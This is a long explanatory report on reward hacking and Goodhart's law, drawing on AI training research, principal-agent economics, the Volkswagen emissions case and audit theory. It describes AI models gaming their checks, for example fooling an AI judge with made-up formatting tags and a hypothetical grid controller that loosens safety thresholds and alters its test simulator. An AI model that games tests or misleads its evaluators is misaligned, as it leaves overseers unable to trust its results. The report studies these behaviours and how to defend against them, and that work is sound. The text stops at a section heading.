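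The argument is easiest to follow for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and then commit to one of two policies. If no policy is best on both the proxy and the true reward, switching from the policy with the highest true reward to the one with the highest proxy score raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A similar switch exists if no policy is worst on both. Otherwise, rescale both rewards so that the shared best policy scores 1 and the shared worst policy scores 0. Now take any policy whose two scores differ, such as one with a proxy score of 0.6 and a true reward of 0.4. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the best and worst policies averages 0.5 on both rewards, so switching to this policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A proxy is safe only if every policy scores the same on both rescaled rewards.

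Some agents can't commit in this way and must choose anew at each step. For these agents, Skalse and colleagues use the fact that a policy's total reward depends linearly on its visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each situation. The proxy and the goal therefore each have a direction in which they rise fastest. Unless those directions are the same, some small change in the visit counts raises the proxy and lowers the goal, and a set of visit counts with volume has room for that change.

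Considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or only those that act with very little randomness, doesn't help, because both sets still have volume. People can also vary their behavior in small steps. A manager can falsify one record in twenty or one in nineteen, and can move staff from unmeasured to measured work an hour at a time.

### Finite sets of policies

The result changes if the agent must choose from a finite set of policies. Another theorem by Skalse and colleagues, in its corrected form, applies when the policies' visit counts, plotted as points, don't all lie on one line. For any true reward J₁, there is then a reward J₂ that doesn't give every policy the same value and is unhackable, even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as J₁ does.

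This is because, if the true reward is gradually changed into its opposite, two policies must eventually swap places in the ranking, and they tie just before they swap. At the first tie, the changed reward no longer ranks one of those policies above the other, but it has not reversed the order of any pair.

The original version required only two policies with different visit counts, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this isn't enough. With just two policies, a proxy is perfect if it ranks them correctly, hackable if it reverses them and useless if it ties them.

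This result is less useful to a principal than it seems. The construction starts from the true reward, which the principal usually can't write down. And if the list of policies is long and they differ only slightly, a small departure from the true reward will reverse the ranking of two of them, so an unhackable proxy has to stay very close to the true goal.

### Imperfect world models

Even a perfect reward would not rule out gaming if the agent plans with a faulty model of the world. Many AI systems learn by practising in a world model, a simulation of how their surroundings respond to their actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that actually performs better. On any set of policies with volume, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value.

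The proof needed a new method because a policy's value isn't linear in the world model's probabilities. The finite-list guarantee also doesn't carry over, although the counterexample is mild. It is a task with three policies, where no imperfect but safe model exists only because every possible world model ranks the policies correctly.

More usefully for designers, the paper adds a tolerance. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and call a model unsafe only if it and reality disagree about two policies by more than ε in each direction. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next. No such disagreement can occur if the agent plans no further ahead than

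H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] steps.

With a tolerance of one step's maximum reward (ε = 1) and errors of at most 1 percentage point (δ = 0.01), the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon to 101 steps. An imperfect model can therefore be safe enough for short plans but not for long ones.

### Neglect of what nobody measures

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, take a different route, through the economics of effort. They start from five axioms:

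- The quality of the work has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent's effort is limited.
- When the agent has several tools, combining them creates new dimensions of quality, such as whether it passes one tool's output correctly to the next.

Let w be the true value of one dimension and r the reward the evaluation gives for it. The agent partly shares the principal's goal and partly chases the score, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the score drives it. Wang and Huang assume that the agent behaves as if it valued each dimension at an "effective weight":

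- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation measures the dimension,
- (1 − λ)w if it doesn't.

Unmeasured dimensions lose the most weight relative to their true value. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into them than the principal would want, as long as both the agent and the principal would put some effort into every dimension. They also prove that the total value of the work falls below the best possible. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom reached the same general conclusion about human employees in 1991.

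For example, a teacher might divide one unit of time between reading, which the school tests, and science, which it doesn't. The two subjects are equally valuable, the result in each is the square root of the time spent on it, and the reward weight on reading is 1. The best split is half and half, which gives a total value of √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41. If test scores supply half of the teacher's motivation (λ = 0.5), the effective weights are 1 for reading and 0.5 for science. Because results are square roots of time, the teacher divides time in proportion to the squares of these weights, which is 1 to 0.25, or 0.8 to 0.2. The total value is then √0.8 + √0.2 ≈ 1.34.

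| How far the score drives the teacher (λ) | Time on reading | Time on science | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 23% |

Distortion is unavoidable in this model, but it may be too small to matter. A principal might accept a 5% loss if the reward makes the teacher work harder overall. The model excludes that possibility because it fixes total effort. Averages can also hide serious harm. If the work is only as good as its weaker half, the loss from the 0.8 to 0.2 split is 37%. At the Bristol Eye Hospital, shorter waits for new patients did not make up for the harm to those who lost their sight.

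The teacher in this example neglects science but doesn't cheat, and the extra reading lessons do pupils some good. Wang and Huang call all such distortion reward hacking, but their theorem doesn't show that an agent will falsify anything. They address that possibility separately, conjecturing that agents above some level of capability will put effort into making their work harder to evaluate.

The model is useful in practice for AI systems because developers can inspect the program that produces the score. They can estimate how heavily the program rewards each quality and compare this with what they want. For example, if human raters can't easily tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing mistake, the program will reward pleasing answers too heavily, and developers should expect flattery.

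### The claim about tools

Wang and Huang also argue that gaming gets worse without limit as developers give an agent more tools. With T tools, they assume at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2

dimensions of quality, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. A developer who can afford five checks per tool covers 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. The share covered goes to zero as long as spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

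Wang and Huang think it nearly always will. But they also assume that α stays constant, which isn't necessarily true. If each tool interacts with only ten others, however many tools there are, the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of tools, and a budget that grows at the same rate can keep up.

Even when coverage does vanish, the conclusion that the harm grows doesn't follow from what they prove. Suppose there are a great many equally valuable qualities, with square-root output and an agent half driven by the score, as before. The loss depends on what happens to the rewards as coverage shrinks:

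| Share of qualities measured | Loss if the reward weight on each stays at 1 | Loss if the same total reward goes to fewer qualities |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 5% | 5% |
| One tenth | 4% | 29% |
| One hundredth | 0.5% | 71% |

In the middle column the loss nearly disappears, because the agent's remaining concern for the true goal guides almost all of its effort. An agent with many tools causes a large loss only if strong rewards are concentrated on the few things its developer checks. That does happen, for instance when a coding agent's whole score depends on passing a set of tests, but it is an additional assumption.

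### How much a safe objective must specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that runs an electricity grid and earns rewards for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also alters the simulator so that it still passes the tests. The designer can forbid either trick after thinking of it, but can't list every possible trick beforehand.

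Marklund and colleagues assume that the objective depends only on outcomes, that the designer fixes it before the agent learns about its surroundings, and that the agent is capable enough to find the policy that maximises it. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, so the objective must identify safe ones for a huge range of circumstances. They prove that the information it must contain is at least D/p. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried (the highest such chance, if outcomes differ), and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. For the grid, they suggest that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of terabytes.

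That estimate depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. In the simplest version of their model, if one outcome in a hundred is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the designer wants a safe result half the time, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, less than a typical digital photo. If safe outcomes are a million times rarer, it rises only to about 12 million. The bound reaches terabytes only if safe or attainable outcomes are rarer than this by an enormous factor.

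The proof also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value, but the values of different groups remain independent. People's preferences are much more regular than that. For example, someone who objects to one blackout probably objects to the rest.

### Hackable does not mean hacked

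A hackable pair makes gaming possible, but an agent may never game it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) simulated small artificial worlds, such as grids with a goal in one corner. They paired random true rewards with proxies that ranged from near-copies to unrelated rewards, and trained agents on the proxies under increasing optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose at first and then fell. This pattern was common but not universal, even though the impossibility theorem applies to the full range of policies in these worlds. The percentage depends on the mix of random rewards the researchers chose, so it doesn't show how often the pattern would occur in hospitals or chatbots.

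Their explanation is geometric. The available policies, plotted by visit counts, form a solid with flat faces and corners, and an agent that maximises a reward ends up at the corner furthest in that reward's direction. A proxy that points in nearly the same direction as the true reward often leads to the same corner. If the angle between them is large enough, the agent ends up at a different corner, and the true reward may drop sharply.

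The size of the proxy's errors also matters. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat the proxy as the true goal plus an error. If both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising among cases with higher and higher proxy scores. When the goal's variance is twice that of an unrelated error, each extra point on the proxy corresponds to a gain of about two-thirds of a point on the goal, on average. The correlation between proxy and goal still approaches zero among the very highest scores, but they call this case benign because the loss of correlation does no harm.

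A proxy is less reliable when its errors are occasionally enormous. If luck moves exam marks by a few points, good students still get the top marks, but if a few students have seen the exam in advance, most of the top marks go to them. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which huge errors tend to occur where the true value is low, so the goal falls towards its minimum as the proxy rises. Their model covers selecting high scorers, but not agents who deliberately create errors. An agent that can forge its own results may turn small errors into enormous ones.

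### Premises a designer can deny

The proofs about rewards assume that the proxy ranks some behaviour differently from the goal, which isn't true in the second-price auction. If the rivals bid honestly, a bidder's gain, win or lose, equals the object's value to its new owner minus the highest rival bid. The bidder can't change that rival bid, so the reward ranks every bid as the seller's goal does. The impossibility theorem is no obstacle where designers can build such a reward, but they seldom can for teaching or nursing, where no payment rule makes the agent's gain track the full value of the work.

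The same point weakens Wang and Huang's axiom about evaluation. They argue that a single score must leave most dimensions uncontrolled, yet they define the true goal as a single weighted sum. If the school could measure the combined value of reading and science, both subjects would have an effective weight of 1 and the teacher would split the time equally, whatever λ was. A single score can therefore cover every dimension. Wang and Huang concede that their result fails when an evaluation does this, as formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) might, but they consider this unrealistic for AI systems in general.

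A designer can also restrict what the agent can do. The impossibility theorem applies only when the set of possible behaviours is rich, and Skalse and colleagues list limiting the set of policies among the ways to prevent reward hacking. Most designers can't limit an agent to a short list of policies, but they can still block many of the ways to cheat, as Thaman's hardening experiment showed.

Others reject the strict standard, under which a proxy is hackable if it misranks, even slightly, two policies that nobody would use. Skalse and colleagues accept that this standard is arguably too strict. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) replace it with a comparison to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for smooth traffic because the two go together when people drive normally. On their definition, self-driving cars hack this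 proxy only if maximising it makes journeys worse than under normal driving. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that an agent can improve on the base policy, by at least a calculable amount, if its training penalises it enough for straying from that policy. The penalty restrains the agent but does not correct the proxy.

The principal can also use several proxies or revise a faulty one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against a set of plausible proxies, each sufficiently correlated with the true reward, so that exploiting the quirks of one is less likely to benefit the agent. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a faulty proxy and correct it in rounds. They train an agent on the proxy, show people its behaviour beside that of a safer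 reference policy, and ask which is better. Where the proxy ranked the two wrongly, they add a correction that mainly lowers the score of the worse behaviour, and retrain the agent.

The method is based on the observation that a bad proxy may be wrong about only a few kinds of step. In tests on standard reward-hacking tasks, it matched or beat the alternatives with far fewer comparisons. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the judges' answers with a formula based on the true reward. Real judges would have to recognise the better behaviour themselves, and an agent that games the proxy well may also look good to them.

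## The view that incentives should be weaker or less predictable

A principal who can't find a perfect proxy can still reduce how much an agent gains by exploiting an imperfect one. One way is to weaken the incentive or, with an AI system, to limit how strongly training optimises for the proxy. The other is to keep the incentive strong but hide or randomise the measure, so that the agent can't tell which shortcut would be rewarded.

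### Why so many jobs pay a fixed wage

The economic case for weak incentives comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991). The paper tries to explain why employers pay for results far less often than standard theory predicted. For example, home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus or penalty for timely completion, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often include one.

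Their explanation is that most jobs have several parts, and a reward for one part draws effort away from the others. Suppose a teacher divides effort between reading, which the school tests, and reasoning, which it can't test. If α is the bonus per unit of measured reading, the school does best by setting

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on reading and reasoning, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how quickly each becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is therefore the amount of reasoning that each extra unit of reading displaces. The denominator grows with the teacher's dislike of risk (r) and the noise in the test (σ²), so an increase in either makes the bonus smaller.

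Suppose the test has no noise, and an extra hour is worth £10 if spent on reading and £12 if spent on reasoning. If each extra hour of reading displaces half an hour of reasoning, the school gains £10 and loses £6, so the best bonus is £4. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −£2, a fine for good results. Teachers could avoid the fine by deliberately letting scores fall, so the best workable bonus is zero. But if reading lessons make reasoning easier to teach, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is more than £10. Even with a perfectly accurate test, the case for paying teachers by test scores depends on how teaching reading affects the teaching of reasoning.

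Holmström and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be best even for an agent who doesn't mind risk. Suppose a builder will willingly work 40 hours for a fixed fee and has no preference between spending them on speed, which the owner can measure, and on care, which the owner can't. The builder will then divide the hours as the owner asks. But if the owner adds any bonus for speed, however small, the builder will spend all 40 hours on speed, and a job done without any care is worthless.

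The result is this stark because the builder is otherwise indifferent. A builder who took some pride in careful work would shift only slightly in response to a small bonus, much like the teacher in Wang and Huang's model, so a modest bonus might be worth paying.

The argument is mainly about neglected work, but Holmström and Milgrom point out that it also applies to manipulation. If a stronger bonus leads agents to put effort into doctoring the measure, the principal should weaken it until the loss from doctoring balances the gain in honest work. They mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils test answers in order to earn a better performance rating.

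Dividing up the work can let an employer keep strong incentives for some tasks. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. A school could do this by assigning basic skills and reasoning to different teachers. A surgeon's work is harder to divide because speed and care are both part of the same operation.

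Some evidence from business fits the theory. Franchisees of fast-food chains such as McDonald's kept at least 90% of their revenue after royalties, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus on sales or profit. A franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, which a manager on a sales bonus would lack. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring each person's sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. These patterns suggest that firms weaken incentives where the theory implies they should, but don't show how much gaming the firms avoided.

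### Limiting optimisation in AI training

An AI system in training earns no wage, but its developer can limit how far the system moves towards whatever scores highest. The simplest way is to stop training early. A more common way is to penalise the system for moving away from a reference model, usually the version that existed before this stage of training. In the standard version, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, developers maximise

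average score − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model π has moved from the reference model π_ref. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each one is under π than under π_ref. The developer chooses β, and a larger β means a weaker incentive.

If training fully optimizes this formula, each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add to 1. Suppose the reference model uses a certain trick once in 1,000 attempts, and the trick scores one point more than an honest answer. With β = 0.5, the odds of the trick rise about sevenfold, but it remains rare. With β = 0.1, the odds rise about 22,000-fold, and the model uses the trick in about 96% of its answers.

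The same multiplier applies to a rare honest answer that scores one point more, so the penalty limits real improvement as well as gaming. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma, in which a strong penalty keeps the system close to the reference model even if that model is poor, while a weak one lets the system exploit the flaws in the score.

### How well the limits work

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured both sides of this dilemma. They trained small models from the Qwen 2.5 family to solve school mathematics problems. In some runs the score came from another small AI model acting as judge, and in others from a fixed rule that checked the final answer and its format. The table gives the share of test problems the trained models really solved:

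| Scorer and size of trained model | Before training | No penalty | Distance penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| AI judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Fixed rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Fixed rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

When an AI judged the answers and there was no penalty, the larger model almost stopped solving problems. Models trained this way learned to fool the judge, for instance by filling their answers with brackets and made-up formatting tags. The penalty prevented this. When the fixed rule scored the answers, there was much less to exploit, and the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 percentage points. Some developers, including those of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have dropped the penalty for tasks scored by rules.

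The last column shows the paper's own alternative, which penalises the model when a slight change in its settings would change the score sharply, rather than tying the model to its starting point. The method assumes that small changes tend to alter the score of tricks but not of sound answers. Ackermann and colleagues concede that it could make matters worse if a trick worked over a wide range of settings.

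Early stopping alone did less well in a separate test of general instruction-following, where each run was stopped according to the model's win rate, or how often its answers beat a set of reference answers. The smallest model did not improve without another restraint, and the middle one's win rate rose only from 20.6% to 21.7%, compared with 27.6% when the distance penalty was added. The largest model's win rate rose from 26.3% to 44.2% with early stopping alone, and to 52.8% with the penalty.

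It is hard to choose when to stop training, because the true reward can't be observed during it. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule with a guarantee, based on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Suppose the developer knows that this angle is at most 30 degrees. As training continues, the directions still open to the agent turn further away from the proxy's direction. While they are within 60 degrees of it, they are within 90 degrees of the true reward's direction, so the true reward can't fall. Beyond 60 degrees it might fall, so training stops. The guarantee may fail if the angle is larger than the developer estimated, but a cautiously large estimate stops training while the true reward could still rise.

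Training in smaller steps can also reduce gaming with little or no loss of score. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, several step sizes (how much each round of training changes the model) earned almost the same score. With the smallest of these, the wrong answer's share of rewarded answers stayed close to its starting level of about 13%, but with steps three times as large, it rose by 60 percentage points. The model is small enough to calculate every probability exactly, but the right step size for a large model may be very different.

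*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the distance penalty can fail completely if the scorer occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose a bug awards 10,000 points to an answer that the reference model gives once in a million attempts. A trained model that gives it once in a thousand raises its average score by about 10 points, yet its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.006, because 99.9% of its answers are the same as before. The penalty is therefore tiny, and the model is no more useful than it was. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of such errors in the existing reward models they tested, but warn that future sources of reward may have them.

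The reference model may also be less trustworthy than it seems. Developers usually train it to predict what people would write. In an unfamiliar situation, it has to assign some probability to many different actions, including some that the people it imitates would never take, so the penalty for those actions is small. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this makes the penalty unreliable when the agent is sufficiently advanced. They add that systems in 2024 were too weak to show the full effect.

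### Keeping the agent guessing

The idea of hiding the measure dates back to at least 1830, when the philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended that candidates for the civil service not be told which part of the syllabus their examination would cover, so that they would have to study all of it. U.S. News came to a similar conclusion about its rankings of American law schools. It ranked them by a published formula, and some schools responded by cutting full-time places to raise their average entry scores, or by creating jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would no longer disclose its full method.

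Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, work out when this pays. An agent does two tasks, and one of them is λ times as costly to the agent as the other. Only the agent knows which. The principal wants both done and values the result at

(δ × the smaller effort + the larger effort) / (δ + 1),

where a larger δ means that balance matters more. If δ is 3, efforts of 4 and 4 are worth 4, but efforts of 8 and 0 are worth only 2.

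Published piece rates can't achieve this balance. Suppose the tasks are teaching reading and teaching science, and λ is 1.25. A teacher who finds science harder will do both only if science pays exactly 25% more per unit. The school could offer that contract alongside one that pays 25% more for reading, meant for teachers who find reading harder, and let each teacher choose. But a teacher who finds science easier would pick the contract that pays extra for science and teach only science. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of such contracts gets both kinds of teacher to work on both subjects.

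Now suppose the school announces that it will pay for only one of the two subjects, and will toss a coin at the end of the year to decide which. A teacher who didn't mind risk would still teach only the easier subject, because each is equally likely to pay. A risk-averse teacher wants some income whichever way the coin falls, and so teaches both. If the teacher does enough work to cover both subjects at all, the model implies that

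effort on the easier subject − effort on the harder one = ln λ / (rβ),

where β is the pay per unit and r again measures the dislike of risk. Take λ = 1.25 and pay of £10 per unit. A mildly cautious teacher, who would give up 50p to avoid a coin toss for £10, does 2.2 units more of the easier subject. A teacher who would give up £2.40 to avoid the same toss does only 0.4 units more.

People who dislike risk want higher pay to accept a random scheme. For any such scheme, some published contract gets the same total effort with less risk, so the random scheme is worthwhile only if the principal gains enough from more balanced effort across the tasks. According to Ederer and colleagues, this is more likely when the agent only slightly prefers one task, strongly dislikes risk, and does tasks that are worth little without each other. It also helps if the noise in the two measures is small or highly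 correlated. The published contract is better if the principal already knows which task the agent prefers, if the agent is nearly indifferent to risk, or if the principal doesn't much mind uneven effort.

Two assumptions favour opacity in this comparison. The model excludes complicated pay formulas, one of which could in theory do better than the coin toss. It also excludes Holmström and Milgrom's remedy, in which the principal splits the job between two people.

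Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score, so it lacks the insurance motive. Tossing a coin to choose between two scorers therefore has much the same effect on such a system as averaging their scores. Hidden tests restrain AI systems differently, by preventing memorisation.

### Open about the process, silent about the details

Bevan and Hood propose a version of this for public services, with targets that are "transparent in process and in retrospect but not in real time". The government would publish how it chooses what to measure and, afterwards, what it measured and found, but managers would not know the exact measure or date beforehand. Similarly, lottery players can know everything about the procedure without knowing which numbers will be drawn, and drivers may know where speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on or the exact speed that triggers them.

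Secrecy matters more when the target is specific. Advance notice that inspectors will count waiting times in the last week of March gives a manager much more to exploit than notice of an assessment against a general standard, such as safe care. Bevan and Hood would add random visits and more face-to-face scrutiny, partly because staff talk to inspectors. They cite a finding that nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia rarely leave without a useful tip-off from an employee. They expect these measures to reduce gaming but not end it, and they had no trial to show how large the reduction would be.

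### Volkswagen and the predictable test

The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows how an agent can exploit a test it can recognise. American regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote engine software that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls in full during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

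Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015 and said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Regulators then made their tests harder to recognise. The American agency announced extra tests and declined to tell manufacturers what they would involve. From September 2017 the European Union required new models to pass a test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. The rules for the road test are public, but the traffic, the weather and the exact pattern of speeds vary between drives, so the test comes close to what Bevan and Hood had proposed.

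Diesel cars approved under the European road test have been much cleaner in ordinary driving than the previous generation, which on one 2014 estimate emitted about seven times the limit on average. Unpredictability can't explain all of the improvement, because a road test is also a better proxy for pollution on the road, and the scandal had made cheating much riskier. The published rules also leave some room for gaming, because they set bounds on temperature and driving style, and some cars emit considerably more outside those bounds.

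### Secret tests for AI models

Public test questions for AI models end up on the web and then in the training data for later models. Test designers respond by keeping questions secret or replacing them regularly. MathArena (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics contest problems as soon as the contests take place. Its designers found strong signs that models had already seen the problems from a well-known 2024 contest.

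Liang, Garg and Moghaddam looked for the same thing in programming in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025). They gave models bug descriptions from SWE-bench, a public set of real software problems, and asked which file needed fixing without showing them the code. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench's own problems and 53% on problems from projects outside it. The gap suggests that part of a high score on SWE-bench comes from memory, though some of the gap may arise because the projects in SWE-bench are famous. An agent with network access doesn't need to remember the answer, as the Cursor audit of Claude's programming attempts showed.

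Secret questions can also leak through the scores. On the website Chatbot Arena, users choose the better of two anonymous models' answers, so there are no fixed questions to memorise. Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each had a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 20 points better than it was. A secret test therefore needs a limit on how often each developer may take it.

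### Objections to secrecy and weak incentives

A principal may use secrecy against the agent. *Opaque Contracts* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2023) describes a firm with two divisions of equal size, in one of which bonuses cost the firm four times as much per dollar paid. If the firm is open, it offers a bonus of 1/3 in the expensive division and 4/3 in the cheap one, where 1 is what a met target is worth to the firm. It can earn about 4% more by truthfully telling all employees only that half of them will get 1/4 and the other half 2. All employees then work equally hard, and the firm secretly gives the lower bonus to the expensive division. Employees in that division work about 66% harder than they would have under the open scheme, for a bonus a quarter smaller.

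As employees in this firm become more risk-averse, the firm's gain from opacity shrinks to nothing, which is the opposite of the effect in Ederer's model. The firm has only one task, so uncertainty can't balance effort better and is only a drawback. Secrecy can serve the true goal when it hides which task will count, but hiding who gets what may only move money from one group to another.

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, accepts secrecy and randomisation as defences but warns that they damage trust, and that the law may require openness. Secrecy and randomisation also slow learning, because agents improve faster when they find out promptly what they did well. Publishing the details afterwards, as Bevan and Hood suggest, lets agents check that the principal kept to the announced process, but it doesn't help an honest manager decide what to improve this year.

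Secrecy also becomes less effective over time. If a principal reveals last year's measures, agents can make a good guess at this year's unless the range of possible measures is wide. The firm Haupt and Hitzig describe profits only until its employees notice that the bonus depends on their division. Replacing the measures regularly helps, but it makes results harder to compare from year to year.

The main objection to weak incentives is that they also weaken honest effort. In March 2003, according to official figures, almost no patients in England had been waiting more than a year for planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Bevan and Hood report that none of the other three had targets as strong as England's. Some of England's advantage may have come from gaming, but few patients would have preferred the longer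 waits. Under Holmström and Milgrom's formula, a weak incentive is better only where the measured work displaces other work that matters. A strong incentive is better where it displaces little, as when an ambulance service shortens its response times by answering calls faster.

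## The view that audits and penalties can deter gaming

A principal can keep a strong incentive and still discourage gaming by checking some of the results and penalising agents who gamed them. This can work even if the proxy is flawed and the agent is selfish, as long as the agent fears the penalty and somebody is willing to impose it.

### The deterrence condition

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from spending their time and money on something else. On this account, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

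Suppose an agent gains g from gaming that nobody notices. With probability q, an auditor catches the agent, who then loses L and doesn't get the gain. On average, gaming brings

(1 − q)g − qL.

Honest work brings nothing extra, so gaming does not pay when

q ≥ g/(g + L).

If a manager can gain £100 by altering a record and would lose £400 if caught, the chance of getting caught must be at least 100/(100 + 400), or 20%, to deter the alteration. If an audit finds only 80% of the gaming it examines, the principal has to audit at least 25% of cases to reach that chance. If a manager who is caught misses out on the gain but loses nothing more, detection must be certain.

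Mistaken convictions raise the audit rate needed to deter gaming, because honest agents then risk being penalised too. If the same audits also convict 5% of the honest agents they examine, the principal has to audit about 26% of cases, and honest agents lose an average of about £5 each.

Audits are expensive and fines are cheap to impose, so raising fines and auditing less can save money. For example, raising the penalty from £400 to £9,900 can cut the chance of detection needed for deterrence from 20% to 1%. Becker shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous fine. But the studies he cites, of seven serious crimes in the United States, found that offence rates usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. Becker infers that offenders like taking risks, in which case a tiny chance of an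 enormous fine deters them poorly. Judges and juries may also be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh.

Becker aimed to minimise the total cost of crime, including the cost of fighting it, so the best policy usually leaves some crime undeterred. Similarly, a principal should put up with some gaming if further audits would cost more than the harm they prevent.

### The inspection game

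The deterrence condition treats the audit rate as fixed, but auditors also respond to incentives. *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989) calls neglecting this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Someone deciding whether to go out can treat the chance of rain as fixed, but a driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of being caught that way, because police respond to what drivers do.

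The standard model of this situation is the inspection game. Suppose an audit costs the auditor £10 and always detects gaming, and each catch is worth £200 to the auditor. The agent still gains £100 from undetected gaming and loses £400 if caught. If nobody games, audits waste money, so the auditor stops. Gaming is then safe, so everyone games. Every audit would now make a profit of £190, so the auditor checks everything and the agents become honest again.

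The equilibrium lies between these extremes. The auditor is indifferent when the share of cases gamed, multiplied by £200, equals the £10 cost, which happens at 5%. The agent is indifferent when the auditor checks 20% of cases. The table shows what happens when one of the numbers changes:

| Change | Cases audited | Cases gamed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% |
| Penalty rises from £400 to £900 | 10% | 5% |
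| Audit cost falls from £10 to £5 | 20% | 2.5% |
| Value of a catch rises from £200 to £400 | 20% | 2.5% |

A larger penalty reduces auditing but does not change the amount of gaming, which depends only on the auditor's costs and benefits. Tsebelis (1990) concludes that this holds under a wide variety of conditions. This result may explain why many field studies failed to find less crime where punishments were higher, a puzzle described in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009).

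Real people may not behave this way, because the result requires agents to foresee that auditors will audit less when penalties rise. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two laboratory experiments on the game and concludes that punishment does deter, because people think only a limited number of steps ahead.

### Committing to an audit rate

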